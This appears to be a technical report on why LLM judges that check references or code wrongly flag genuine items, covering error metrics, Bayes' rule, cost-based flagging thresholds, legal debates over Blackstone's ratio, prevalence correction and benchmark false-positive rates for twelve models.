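# Why LLM judges flag genuine items as suspicious, and the case for verification tools that put precision first

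## What an LLM judge decides and how its errors are counted

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to generate text. An LLM judge is an LLM used to evaluate a piece of work. Conferences use LLM judges to check whether the references in a manuscript exist, programmers use them to check whether code meets its specification, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers. A judge can make two kinds of error: passing faulty work or flagging work that has nothing wrong with it. The second error matters most when it affects a person. For example, if a tool flags an author's real reference as fabricated, the author has to prove that it exists.

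*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines LLM judging broadly, as the use of LLMs to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. This includes tasks where the model compares several answers and ranks them. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) separates those from "point-wise" judgments, in which the model sees only one candidate. Checking a reference or a proof is point-wise, and the model usually judges it either sound or faulty.

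*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a range of models on a benchmark of 2,526 references, some genuine and some fabricated, presented one at a time. Each reference came with five questions to consider. Is the title plausible, and does it fit known work by these authors? Are the authors real researchers in the field? Is the journal or conference real? Does the year make sense? Does the DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper) look properly formed? A model could answer all five without finding the paper. It had to reply with a label (valid, hallucinated or uncertain), a confidence between 0 and 1, the type of fault if it found one, and a brief reason.

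Judges of code work in much the same way. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a requirement in plain English and a Python function, and asked for a yes or no on whether the function met the requirement. Fuller versions of the prompt also asked for an explanation and, after a "no", a corrected program. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists the same kinds of output for LLM judges in general, calling them a result, an explanation and feedback. Researchers mostly count the result. A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the judge is right, so that about nine in ten verdicts given at 0.9 are correct.

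### Three set-ups

In the simplest set-up, the model has no access to a catalogue and answers from what it learned in training. The training data contains little or nothing from after a cutoff date, so the model has no more record of a genuine paper published last month than of an invented one.

In the next set-up, Kim and colleagues let the model make up to five database lookups per reference, in CrossRef (a registry of DOIs), OpenAlex (an open catalogue of scholarly work) and arXiv (a server for preprints). Each search returns the authors, title, venue, year and DOI of whatever it finds. The model may also answer without searching. If a search finds nothing, the model still has to decide whether the work is invented or just missing from the database.

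The remaining set-up runs ordinary software first and a language model second. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, a rule-based program called bibtex-updater compares each reference with bibliographic records and returns "verified", "hallucinated" or "uncertain". Only the uncertain references go to the model. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, says its own reference checker also starts by matching references against databases and web sources, and uses model reasoning only when the results are inconclusive.

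Some tools reverse the order, so that the model does the reading and rules do the deciding. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe one in which a small model splits a reference into title, authors, journal and year. The program then fetches the closest papers from the search service Semantic Scholar and scores the best match:

$$S = 0.60\,s_t + 0.25\,s_a + 0.15\,s_j$$

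Here $s_t$, $s_a$ and $s_j$ measure how well the title, authors and journal agree, each from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more counts as verified, 60 to 79 as partial, and anything lower as likely hallucinated. If the model fails to extract the authors or the journal, the title score replaces the missing score. One fabricated reference in their test had a perfect title match, an author score of 33.3 and no journal, so it scored 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3 and passed. Conversely, a genuine paper that Semantic Scholar does not return scores zero, and the tool flags it.

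### The four cells

Suppose a judge checks 100 references, of which 10 are fabricated. It flags 8 of the fabricated ones, and 9 genuine ones as well.

| | Fabricated (10) | Genuine (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (17) | 8 correct flags | 9 wrong flags |
| Passed (83) | 2 misses | 81 correct passes |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of faulty items that the judge flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10%. Both sound respectable. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and here it is 8 of 17, or 47%, so more than half of the flags are wrong. (Precision also drops as faults get rarer, even if the judge stays exactly the same.)

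Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89%. A program that passed every reference without checking it would score 90%. So would a judge that caught 5 of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5 genuine references, because accuracy counts missed fakes and wrong flags together. When nine tenths of the references are genuine, a judge can score near 90% while catching almost any number of the fakes and wrongly flagging a good many genuine references.

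Researchers therefore tend to report other summaries. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. With TP for correct flags, FP for wrong flags, FN for misses and TN for correct passes, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{16}{27} \approx 0.59$$

The correct passes do not appear in the formula. Add 900 genuine references to the example and let the judge pass all of them: the false-positive rate falls from 10% to under 1%, and F1 does not move. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells:

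$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = \frac{630}{1127} \approx 0.56$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and a judge whose flags are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because a judge scores high only by doing well in all four cells of the confusion matrix, whereas accuracy and F1 can be misleadingly high on unbalanced data.

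Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer another measure, the average of the detection rate and the share of genuine items passed (0.85 in the example above). It doesn't change with the mix of items, which suits their purpose of comparing how often different AI models misbehave. But one of their own cases shows that the right measure depends on the purpose. Two judges look at 1,000 items, 200 of them faulty. Judge A flags 50 faulty items and 20 sound ones. Judge B flags 40 faulty items and no sound ones. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for A, 0.61 to 0.60, and Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. The Matthews coefficient, calculated from the same counts, is higher for B, 0.41 to 0.35. If every flag is an accusation, A makes twenty false accusations to catch ten more faulty items, and it is hard to see why anyone would want A. The detection rate and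 the false-positive rate, printed side by side, are more useful than any of these summaries, and they leave the choice to whoever has to deal with the errors.

A test with no genuine items cannot produce a false-positive rate. Neralla and colleagues ran their tool on 100 references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. People had already confirmed that all 100 were fabricated, and the tool flagged 94. Such a test leaves the "genuine" column of the four-cell table empty, so the false-positive rate would be zero divided by zero, and precision is 100% whatever the tool flags. Neralla and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing out that a tool that flagged every citation would get a perfect score. A single genuine item is too few to give a useful rate. One part of the benchmark by Kim and colleagues has 121 fabricated references and one valid one, and they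 report only the detection rate for that part.

Verdicts such as "partial" and "uncertain" also complicate the counting. The 94 flags above include 28 "partial" verdicts, and without them the detection rate is 66%. Kim and colleagues exclude a language model's "uncertain" verdicts from its rates but count bibtex-updater's as passes. On one set of references, the model DeepSeek-R1 gave no usable verdict for 21.7% of entries because of technical errors. Its detection rate is 0.809 if those entries are excluded and 0.644 if they count as passes. Xin (2026) describes a related problem in *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit of programs that check mathematical answers. A checker that crashed on every input could get credit for rejecting every wrong answer. Both papers recommend reporting coverage, the share of items on which a tool gave a verdict, alongside the error rates.

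### "False positive" means two opposite things

In statistics, the "positive" class is whatever one is looking for. People who check references are looking for fakes, so a false positive is a genuine reference that was flagged. People who grade code and mathematics are usually looking for correct work, so a false positive is incorrect work that the judge accepted. Jin and Chen call it a false negative when a model rejects correct code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the most common "false positives" are programs with bugs that the judge missed. Gupta and Joshi (2026) define a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of the automatic graders that developers use in training language models, and Xin uses the term the same way.

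Precision and recall also change meaning depending on whether accepted or flagged answers count as positives, which is easier to overlook. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. Accepted answers are the positives here, so the precision figure means that nearly every answer the checkers accept is correct, not that they rarely flag correct answers. The recall figure means that they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, which is the false-positive rate when flags count as positives.

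The rest of this report uses the terms of reference checking, even where a cited paper names its errors differently. A wrong flag, or false positive, is a flag on a genuine item, and a miss, or false negative, is a faulty item that the judge does not flag.

### Why references became the main test case

Language models often invent references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of the references that models produced were hallucinated, depending on the model and the date. Zhao and colleagues also audited 111 million references and estimate that four large collections of papers took in 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone.

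References are also unusually easy to check against something outside the model. An expert may need a day to decide whether a technical claim is true, whereas checking a reference only requires finding out whether it leads to a real work by roughly the right people. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) chose citations for that reason in *Phantom References*, as a "more auditable surface" than the claims in a paper. Measuring how often a judge flags genuine items requires items that are certainly genuine, and bibliographic databases hold millions.

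A hallucinated reference is a reference, usually written by a language model, to a work that does not exist. Researchers disagree on whether a real work cited with wrong details should also count, and the answer changes which flags are errors. Zhao and colleagues count only titles that do not exist. Russinovich and colleagues add references whose author list is substantially wrong, but leave out mistakes in venue or year. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, require either that no matching paper can be found or that at least two key details are wrong. Kim and colleagues include 14 types of fault, among them the right paper at the wrong conference and a near-miss title such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need".

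The outside records have gaps as well. Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of references on the first pass. Cleaning up titles and removing non-academic sources lowered the unmatched share to 1.54%, before a final search in Google Scholar. Because some references went unmatched even before ChatGPT, they don't label any individual reference as hallucinated, but measure how far the unmatched share has risen above its earlier level. A screening tool can't rely on that measure because it must classify each reference. When Sakai and colleagues matched the references of 17,842 computational-linguistics papers against databases, 2,950 papers had at least one suspect reference, and checking by hand confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 of them.

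Those first-round flags came from plain title matching and errors in reading the PDFs, not from a language model. A judge that could reason about an odd case might be expected to do better. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, reported a "significant false positive rate" from the automated check it ran in 2026, and gave the example of a real paper whose non-English title the authors had translated. At ACL, the main computational-linguistics conference, experts likewise reviewed every automated flag before the chairs rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted.

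The evidence that LLM judges in general lean towards suspicion is more mixed than these cases suggest. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based graders lean towards accepting answers; in one test on mathematics problems, a model passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Jin and Chen found that models often reject correct programs. Kim and colleagues report false-positive rates that differ more than tenfold across reference checkers. The questions are therefore when and why a judge leans towards suspicion, and how many missed fakes are acceptable when each flag is what Kim and colleagues call "an accusation against a named author".

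## What probability and decision theory say about flagging rare faults

How far to trust a flag depends on three numbers: the detection rate $d$, the false-positive rate $f$, and the prevalence $\pi$, which is the share of all checked items that are faulty. Of all the items a judge sees, a share $d\pi$ are faulty and flagged, and a share $f(1-\pi)$ are genuine and flagged. Precision is the faulty part of that total:

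$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

So a flag multiplies the odds that an item is faulty by $d/f$, whatever those odds were beforehand.

Suppose an editor checks 10,000 references, of which 2% are fabricated, a rate that Kim and colleagues treat as realistic for a conference. That makes 200 fakes and 9,800 genuine references. In their benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a cautious judge, with a detection rate of 0.476 and a false-positive rate of 0.050, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was an aggressive one, with rates of 0.911 and 0.702. At those rates, the cautious judge would catch about 95 fakes and wrongly flag 490 genuine references, a precision of 16%. The aggressive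 judge would catch about 182 fakes and wrongly flag about 6,880 genuine references. Its $d/f$ is only 1.3, so its flag raises the probability that a reference is fake from 2% to just 2.6%, or about one in 39.

With 49 genuine references for every fake, low precision is mostly due to the false-positive rate. If the cautious judge caught every fake and kept its 5% false-positive rate, only 29% of its flags would be right. Halving the false-positive rate instead would bring precision to 28%, even if the judge caught no more fakes. For half the flags to be right, $d/f$ has to reach 49, which for the cautious judge means a false-positive rate just under 1%. A low false-positive rate isn't enough, though. Kim and colleagues also tested a program that only checks whether a reference's DOI leads anywhere. It had the lowest false-positive rate, 4.3%, but it caught only 21.8% of fakes, so its precision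 at 2% prevalence is 9.4%.

| Share of references fabricated | Precision, cautious judge | Precision, aggressive judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 33.4% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 51.4% | 12.6% |
| 30% | 80.3% | 35.7% |

The cautious judge has the higher precision in every row, because prevalence enters both calculations in the same way and only $d/f$ differs. We can therefore use a benchmark to rank judges by precision without knowing how common fakes are where the judges will be used, but we need that prevalence to tell whether the best judge is good enough.

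Even 2% may be too high for some collections. GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Kim and colleagues point out that the share of affected papers is well above the share of affected references. If every paper had 40 references, with five fakes in each of those 53 papers and none in the rest, about 0.14% of all references would be fabricated. The cautious judge would then be right about once in 78 flags.

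### Errors add up over a paper

A paper has many references, and each genuine one is another chance of a wrong flag. If a paper cites 40 genuine works and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong flag is

$$1-(1-f)^{40} = 1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

So a judge with a 5% false-positive rate per reference wrongly flags something in about 87% of honest papers. At a 1% rate, it still does so in 33% of them. To wrongly flag something in only 5% of honest papers, the judge would need a false-positive rate of about 0.13% per reference, or one in 780.

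A conference could act only on papers with several flags. If it required five, 4.8% of honest papers would still meet the threshold, and the conference would miss most papers with a single fake.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is probably false. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Those errors are misses, but wrong flags could cluster for similar reasons, for instance in a paper that cites many works missing from the databases. Clustering would leave the average at two wrong flags per honest paper, but fewer authors would get any and some would get many, making the five-flag threshold less safe than the calculation suggests. If two judges' errors were independent, requiring both to flag would square $d/f$ and raise the cautious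 judge's precision from 16% to 65%, but a second judge that makes the same mistakes adds almost nothing.

### When a flag is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a particular item is faulty, given everything the judge has found. Let $c_{wrong}$ be the cost of a wrong flag and $c_{miss}$ the cost of a miss. Flagging the item has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{wrong}$, and passing it has an expected cost of $p\,c_{miss}$. Flagging is cheaper when

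$$p > \frac{c_{wrong}}{c_{wrong}+c_{miss}}$$

The threshold for flagging is 50% if a wrong accusation and a miss are equally bad, and rises to 10/11, or about 91%, if a wrong accusation is ten times as bad.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. The costs need not be money, but they must all be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found that a well-known loan dataset breaks this rule. Its cost table assigns 0 to refusing a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one, as a lost profit, though the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. Someone setting costs for a reference checker could make the same mistake by counting an author's lost time as a cost in one cell of the table and as a lost benefit in another.

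The cost rule and Bayes' rule together show how good a judge has to be before its bare flag justifies an accusation:

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{c_{wrong}}{c_{miss}}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If 2% of items are faulty and a false flag does ten times as much harm as a missed fault, flagging is worthwhile only when the ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate, $d/f$, exceeds 490. The cautious judge's ratio is 9.5. To exceed 490 at the same detection rate, its false-positive rate would have to be below one in a thousand.

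A confidence that is accurate at one prevalence of fakes is wrong at another, so a user can't avoid the problem by acting only on verdicts that a judge reports with confidence above 0.91. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting the confidence, which multiplies the odds by a single factor. Suppose that on a test set where half the references are fakes, nine in ten "fake" verdicts given at 0.9 are correct, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a collection with 2% fakes, the odds fall to 9 to 49, and the same verdict has a 16% chance of being correct. To be 91% certain there, a user needs a verdict that would have a confidence of 99.8% on the test set. The formula assumes that the fakes and the genuine references are otherwise like those in the test set.

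Most venues can have a person look at a flag before anyone accuses an author. If a review always finds the truth and carries a loss of $h$, sending an item to review has a lower expected loss than passing it when $p > h/c_{miss}$, and lower than accusing outright when $p < 1 - h/c_{wrong}$. If a review carries a twentieth of the loss of a miss, and a wrong accusation carries ten times the loss of a miss, then every item with a probability of fault between 5% and 99.5% should go to a person. A flag from the cautious judge, at 16%, is worth reviewing, but one from the aggressive judge, at 2.6%, falls below the 5% threshold.

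At five minutes per review, checking the cautious judge's 585 flags takes 49 hours, and checking the aggressive judge's flags takes 588 hours. Checking all 10,000 references by hand would take 833 hours and find every fake.

### Ceilings and weighted scores

People often can't agree on how much harm a wrong accusation does. They can instead set the highest acceptable false-positive rate and detect as many faults as possible within that limit, which is called the Neyman–Pearson approach. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best test under such a limit flags the items with the highest likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the item is faulty than if it is genuine. For a reference, the evidence might be a failed search in three databases. The cost rule also uses a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, but bases it on the harm from errors and the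 prevalence of faults instead of a limit on false positives.

A ceiling on the false-positive rate is practical because anyone can check it using genuine items alone. But the 5% customary in statistics is too high, because it puts a wrong flag in 87% of honest papers. Verifying a stricter ceiling takes many genuine items. If a judge flags none of $n$ genuine items, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. The main benchmark of Kim and colleagues has 1,036 genuine references, so even a judge with no wrong flags on it could have a true rate of 0.29%, more than double the 0.13% needed to spare 95% of honest papers. Showing that a judge meets 0.13% would take about 2,300 genuine references with no wrong flags.

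Researchers who want one score that leans towards precision or detection use F-beta, a generalisation of F1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

A miss counts $\beta^2$ times as much as a wrong flag in the denominator of $F_\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$ a wrong flag weighs four times as much as a miss, and with $\beta = 2$ a miss weighs four times as much as a wrong flag. However, prevalence can matter more than the choice of $\beta$, so an F-score from a test set with many fabricated references is a poor guide to screening conference papers. On a benchmark where 54% of the references are fabricated, Kim and colleagues report an F1 of 0.727 for the aggressive judge and 0.627 for the cautious one. At 2% prevalence, the same error rates give 0.05 for the aggressive judge and 0.24 for the cautious one. Even $F_2$, which favours detection, then puts the cautious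 judge ahead, 0.34 to 0.12.

### Costs that differ by category

So far every genuine reference has had the same chance of a wrong flag, and every wrong flag the same cost. Neither is likely to hold. For categories $k$ with $N_k$ items each, the total cost is

$$C=\sum_k N_k\Big[(1-\pi_k)\,f_k\,w_k+\pi_k\,(1-d_k)\,m_k+h_k\big(\pi_k d_k+(1-\pi_k)f_k\big)\Big]$$

Here $w_k$ is the loss a wrong flag causes the person responsible for the item, $m_k$ is the loss from a miss, and $h_k$ is the loss from reviewing a flag.

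A judge can have a low overall false-positive rate and still wrongly flag many references of one kind. In an invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 genuine references are journal articles with DOIs, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of them. The other 1,000 are old books, reports and works with translated titles, and the judge wrongly flags 40% of those. The overall false-positive rate is 4.9%, about the same as the cautious judge's, but 400 of the 490 wrong flags fall on a tenth of the references. If an author needs five minutes to clear up a journal article and an hour for any of the others, those 400 flags take 400 hours of authors' time and the other 90 take seven and a half.

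The threshold for flagging should also vary by category, since each category has its own $w_k$ and $m_k$. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 40%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 3.8%.

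Minimising the total harm may still leave one small group with most of the wrong flags, because the total does not depend on how the harm is distributed. A venue that thinks this unfair has to add a limit on wrong flags for each group.

### Blackstone's ratio

Lawyers have argued about the balance between the two errors for much longer than statisticians have. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person. Writers never agreed on the number. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997) begins with Abraham bargaining with God over how many righteous people would be enough to spare Sodom. Libertarian Guide's *Public Opinion and Due Process* quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham mocking writers who raised the ten to a hundred and then a thousand, until nobody could be punished.

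Blackstone's ten gives the 91% threshold if it means that one type of error is ten times as bad as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for trials, where a ratio of nine gives a threshold of 90%. But Blackstone's sentence, read literally, is about how many errors of each type occur. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, argues that a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell guilty from innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. In reference checking, the ratio likewise depends on how many references are fabricated. If half of 10,000 references are fabricated, the cautious judge misses 2,620 fakes and wrongly flags 250 genuine references, more than ten misses for each wrong flag. If 2% are fabricated, the same judge misses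 105 and wrongly flags 490, nearly five wrong flags for each miss. The ratio is therefore a bad target for anyone designing a judge. DeKay also blames the wish for a fixed ratio of errors, and accepts thresholds based on how bad each error is.

Other critics question how the two kinds of error are weighted. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, asks whether anyone would say it is better to leave ten diseased patients untreated than to operate on one healthy one. A doctor would weigh what the operation does for people who need it against what it does to people who don't. Kaplow also objects to the argument that high stakes justify strict proof, since high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too. He would set the threshold by balancing deterrence of harmful acts against the "chilling" of legitimate ones, which people avoid for fear of a mistaken verdict. In reference checking, deterrence would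 mean that authors check their references because fakes get caught, and chilling would mean that they stop citing works that a tool might fail to find.

Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, adds that the Blackstone principle became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes. He argues that it may now leave innocent defendants worse off once its effects on the whole system are counted, though he concedes that the size of these effects is uncertain. Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, replied that the principle benefits innocent defendants by promoting equality. According to Epps's rejoinder, *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, Johnson also argued that many of the harmful forces would exist without the principle.

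Public opinion doesn't clearly support Blackstone either. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, examined surveys of more than 12,000 people and found that most Americans consider false convictions and false acquittals equally bad, while a sizeable minority consider false acquittals worse.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for rare faults. Someone who weighs both errors equally, as most of those Americans do, needs the probability of a fault to be above 50% to justify an accusation. At 2% prevalence, an item flagged by the cautious judge has a 16% chance of being faulty. Making an accusation on that flag without review makes sense only for someone who thinks a miss is at least five times as bad as a wrong accusation.

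Even a high probability might not be enough to justify an accusation. Legal philosophers discuss a case in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody knows which one did not take part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on that figure alone. Philosophers disagree about why. Calling an author's reference fake because the tool is right 99% of the time would be a similar accusation. But an editor who has searched for the paper and found a different article at its DOI has evidence about that particular reference.

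### The case for favouring detection

All of this changes when a flag is only a prompt to look something up. An author who runs a checker on a manuscript before submitting it accuses nobody, and checking a wrong flag takes a few minutes, while a missed fault may get the paper rejected. Misses are also harder to correct, because a reviewer can clear a wrong flag but nobody looks again at a reference that has passed.

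Kim and colleagues accept this. They recommend ranking judges by false-positive rate when a venue has few reviewers and few fakes, and favouring detection when fakes are common, when a miss would do serious harm, or when people will filter the flags later. One of the tools they suggest when detection matters more is DeepSeek-V3.2, the aggressive judge above. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, another model in their main results, catches slightly more fakes (0.916) with a false-positive rate of 0.161, so there is no reason to accept DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of 0.702.

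How far to favour detection depends on how many checks a person would make to avoid one miss. The table shows the range of that number over which each policy is best, with Sonnet 4.6 as the high-detection judge. These ranges hold if the only burden of a flag is one check and the check always gives the right answer.

| Cheapest policy | Checks worth making to avoid one miss, 2% fabricated | The same, 50% fabricated |
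|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | under 6 | under 1.1 |
| Check the cautious judge's flags | 6 to 13 | 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Check the high-detection judge's flags | 13 to 490 | 1.25 to 11 |
| Check every reference | over 490 | over 11 |

At five minutes each, 13 checks take about an hour. So even at 2% prevalence, anyone who would spend more than an hour to keep one fake reference out of print should choose the high-detection judge, provided that the reviewer catches every wrong flag before passing it on. For an author with 40 genuine references, that judge raises about six wrong flags, which take half an hour to check. The right-hand column better fits someone who has asked a chatbot for a reading list. In that case, checking everything by hand soon becomes sensible, and the choice of judge hardly matters.

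The argument weakens if reviewers get tired and start approving flags without looking, or if a venue passes flags to authors and asks for an explanation. In either case, each wrong flag does much more harm than one unnecessary check.

### Correcting a measured fault rate

Judges also serve to estimate how common faults are in a whole collection, and wrong flags distort that estimate too. The share of items that a judge flags is $q = d\pi + f(1-\pi)$. Solving for the prevalence gives

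$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. The cautious judge flags 5.85% of the 10,000 references. Reporting that as the share of fakes would overstate it by a factor of three. The correction gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.476 − 0.05), or 2%. Lee and colleagues show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For the cautious judge, the raw figure is too high when prevalence is below about 8.7% and too low when it is above that, because misses then outnumber wrong flags.

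The correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the cautious judge's false-positive rate were actually 4% instead of 5%, the same flags would imply that 4.2% of references are fake. If it were 6%, the estimate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists among the method's limitations that the estimate turns negative whenever a test flags fewer items than its false-positive rate alone would produce. The estimate is also unstable when $d$ and $f$ are close (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026), because the formula divides by their difference.

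Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in such an estimate that accounts for both the items the judge screened and the items used to measure its error rates. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fabricated references to measure the cautious judge's rates. A simple version of the formula puts the 95% margin around the 2% estimate at about 3.3 percentage points either way, so we can't rule out that there are no fakes. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, so labelling more genuine references would help far more than labelling more fakes. Lee and colleagues propose a procedure for dividing the labelling effort accordingly.

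When a judge misses most faults, its raw flag rate understates the true fault rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge of automated transaction agents detected roughly a fifth of known fault patterns. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. As a rough illustration, it estimates that if such a judge flagged one item in ten, between 29% and 56% of items could be faulty.

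The judge must make errors at the same rates in the labelled sample and the collection, though the share of faults can differ. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a judge that decided whether pairs of comments on a paper were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on a set built around AI reviews and applied them to pairs of human reviews as well, which they call a plausible but untested assumption. The assumption is riskier for references, because at 2% prevalence a difference of one percentage point in the false-positive rate can double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

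## Benchmark tests on references known to be genuine

All of these calculations depend on the false-positive rate. In 2026, four research groups published tests that used references already known to be genuine. On one set of 3,586 references, one model wrongly flagged none and another wrongly flagged 3,364. The same model's false-positive rate also varies from one set of references to another.

### Where the genuine references come from

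Kim and colleagues took their 1,036 genuine references from DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and from arXiv. Nearly all are papers from five large machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers kept a reference only if its title appeared in at least two databases, its authors matched its venue, and its DOI worked, where it had one. (Just under half did.)

These checks make the labels reliable. They also resemble the tools' own checks, so they remove the genuine references most likely to be wrongly flagged, such as a technical report that only one database lists. A judge's false-positive rate on the remaining references is probably lower than it would be on a real reference list, which may also include books, theses and papers from before 2021.

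Most of the 1,490 fakes are genuine references that were edited, for example to give another paper's authors or a DOI that leads nowhere. GPT-5.1 invented others, the researchers built some to fool checkers, and 108 come from real incidents. In the main part of the benchmark, GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the edited fakes but only 66% of those that a language model had invented. It caught 89% of the 46 fakes from real incidents, so the edited fakes don't seem to make the test unusually easy. They are simpler, though, as 13% have more than one wrong field, compared with 79% of the fakes from real incidents.

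When Kim and colleagues rechecked their data, they found that 27 references labeled as fake in the main part were real. A language model had generated 23 of them, reproducing existing references when asked to invent new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 19 of the 27 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 8, and those flags would have counted as correct under the old labels. Sonnet flagged 70% of these references, compared with 16% of genuine references as a whole. This suggests that the carefully selected DBLP papers are easier to recognize as genuine, though 27 is a small sample.

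Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested their checker on court case citations in briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before language models were in wide use. They assumed that the original citations were correct, but the checker found more than ten that weren't, so some flags that looked like false positives were right. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they give the example of a brief that cited "216 F.3d 659" where the right volume was 276.

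### Twelve models with the same prompt

Kim and colleagues gave twelve models their five-question prompt, with no database access. They ran ten of the models on 5 May 2026 and the two Claude models on 2 September. The main set has 513 genuine references and 606 fakes. The held-out set has 312 genuine references, none of which are in the main set, and 519 fakes.

| Model | Genuine references flagged | Fakes flagged | Genuine references flagged, held-out set |
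|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 47.6% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 50.0% | 10.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 61.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.4% | 90.6% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 91.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 76.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral Large | 25.0% | 71.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 83.7% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.3% | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.1% | 86.0% | 62.8% |
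| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.3% | 89.6% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 91.1% | 72.8% |

The models' false-positive rates differ by a factor of 14. Models that flag more genuine references also tend to catch more fakes, as one would expect if they differed only in how readily they flag references. But GPT-5.1 flags more genuine references than either Claude model and catches fewer fakes, so a high false-positive rate is not always a trade-off for catching more fakes.

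The models rank in nearly the same order on the held-out set, so the differences between them are not due to chance in one sample. DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, but its apparent improvement is mostly due to the missing verdicts described earlier. The individual rates are less certain than the ranking. With 513 genuine references, Gemini 2.5 Pro's true rate on similar papers could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 7%, and in a smaller experiment, rewording the prompt changed models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

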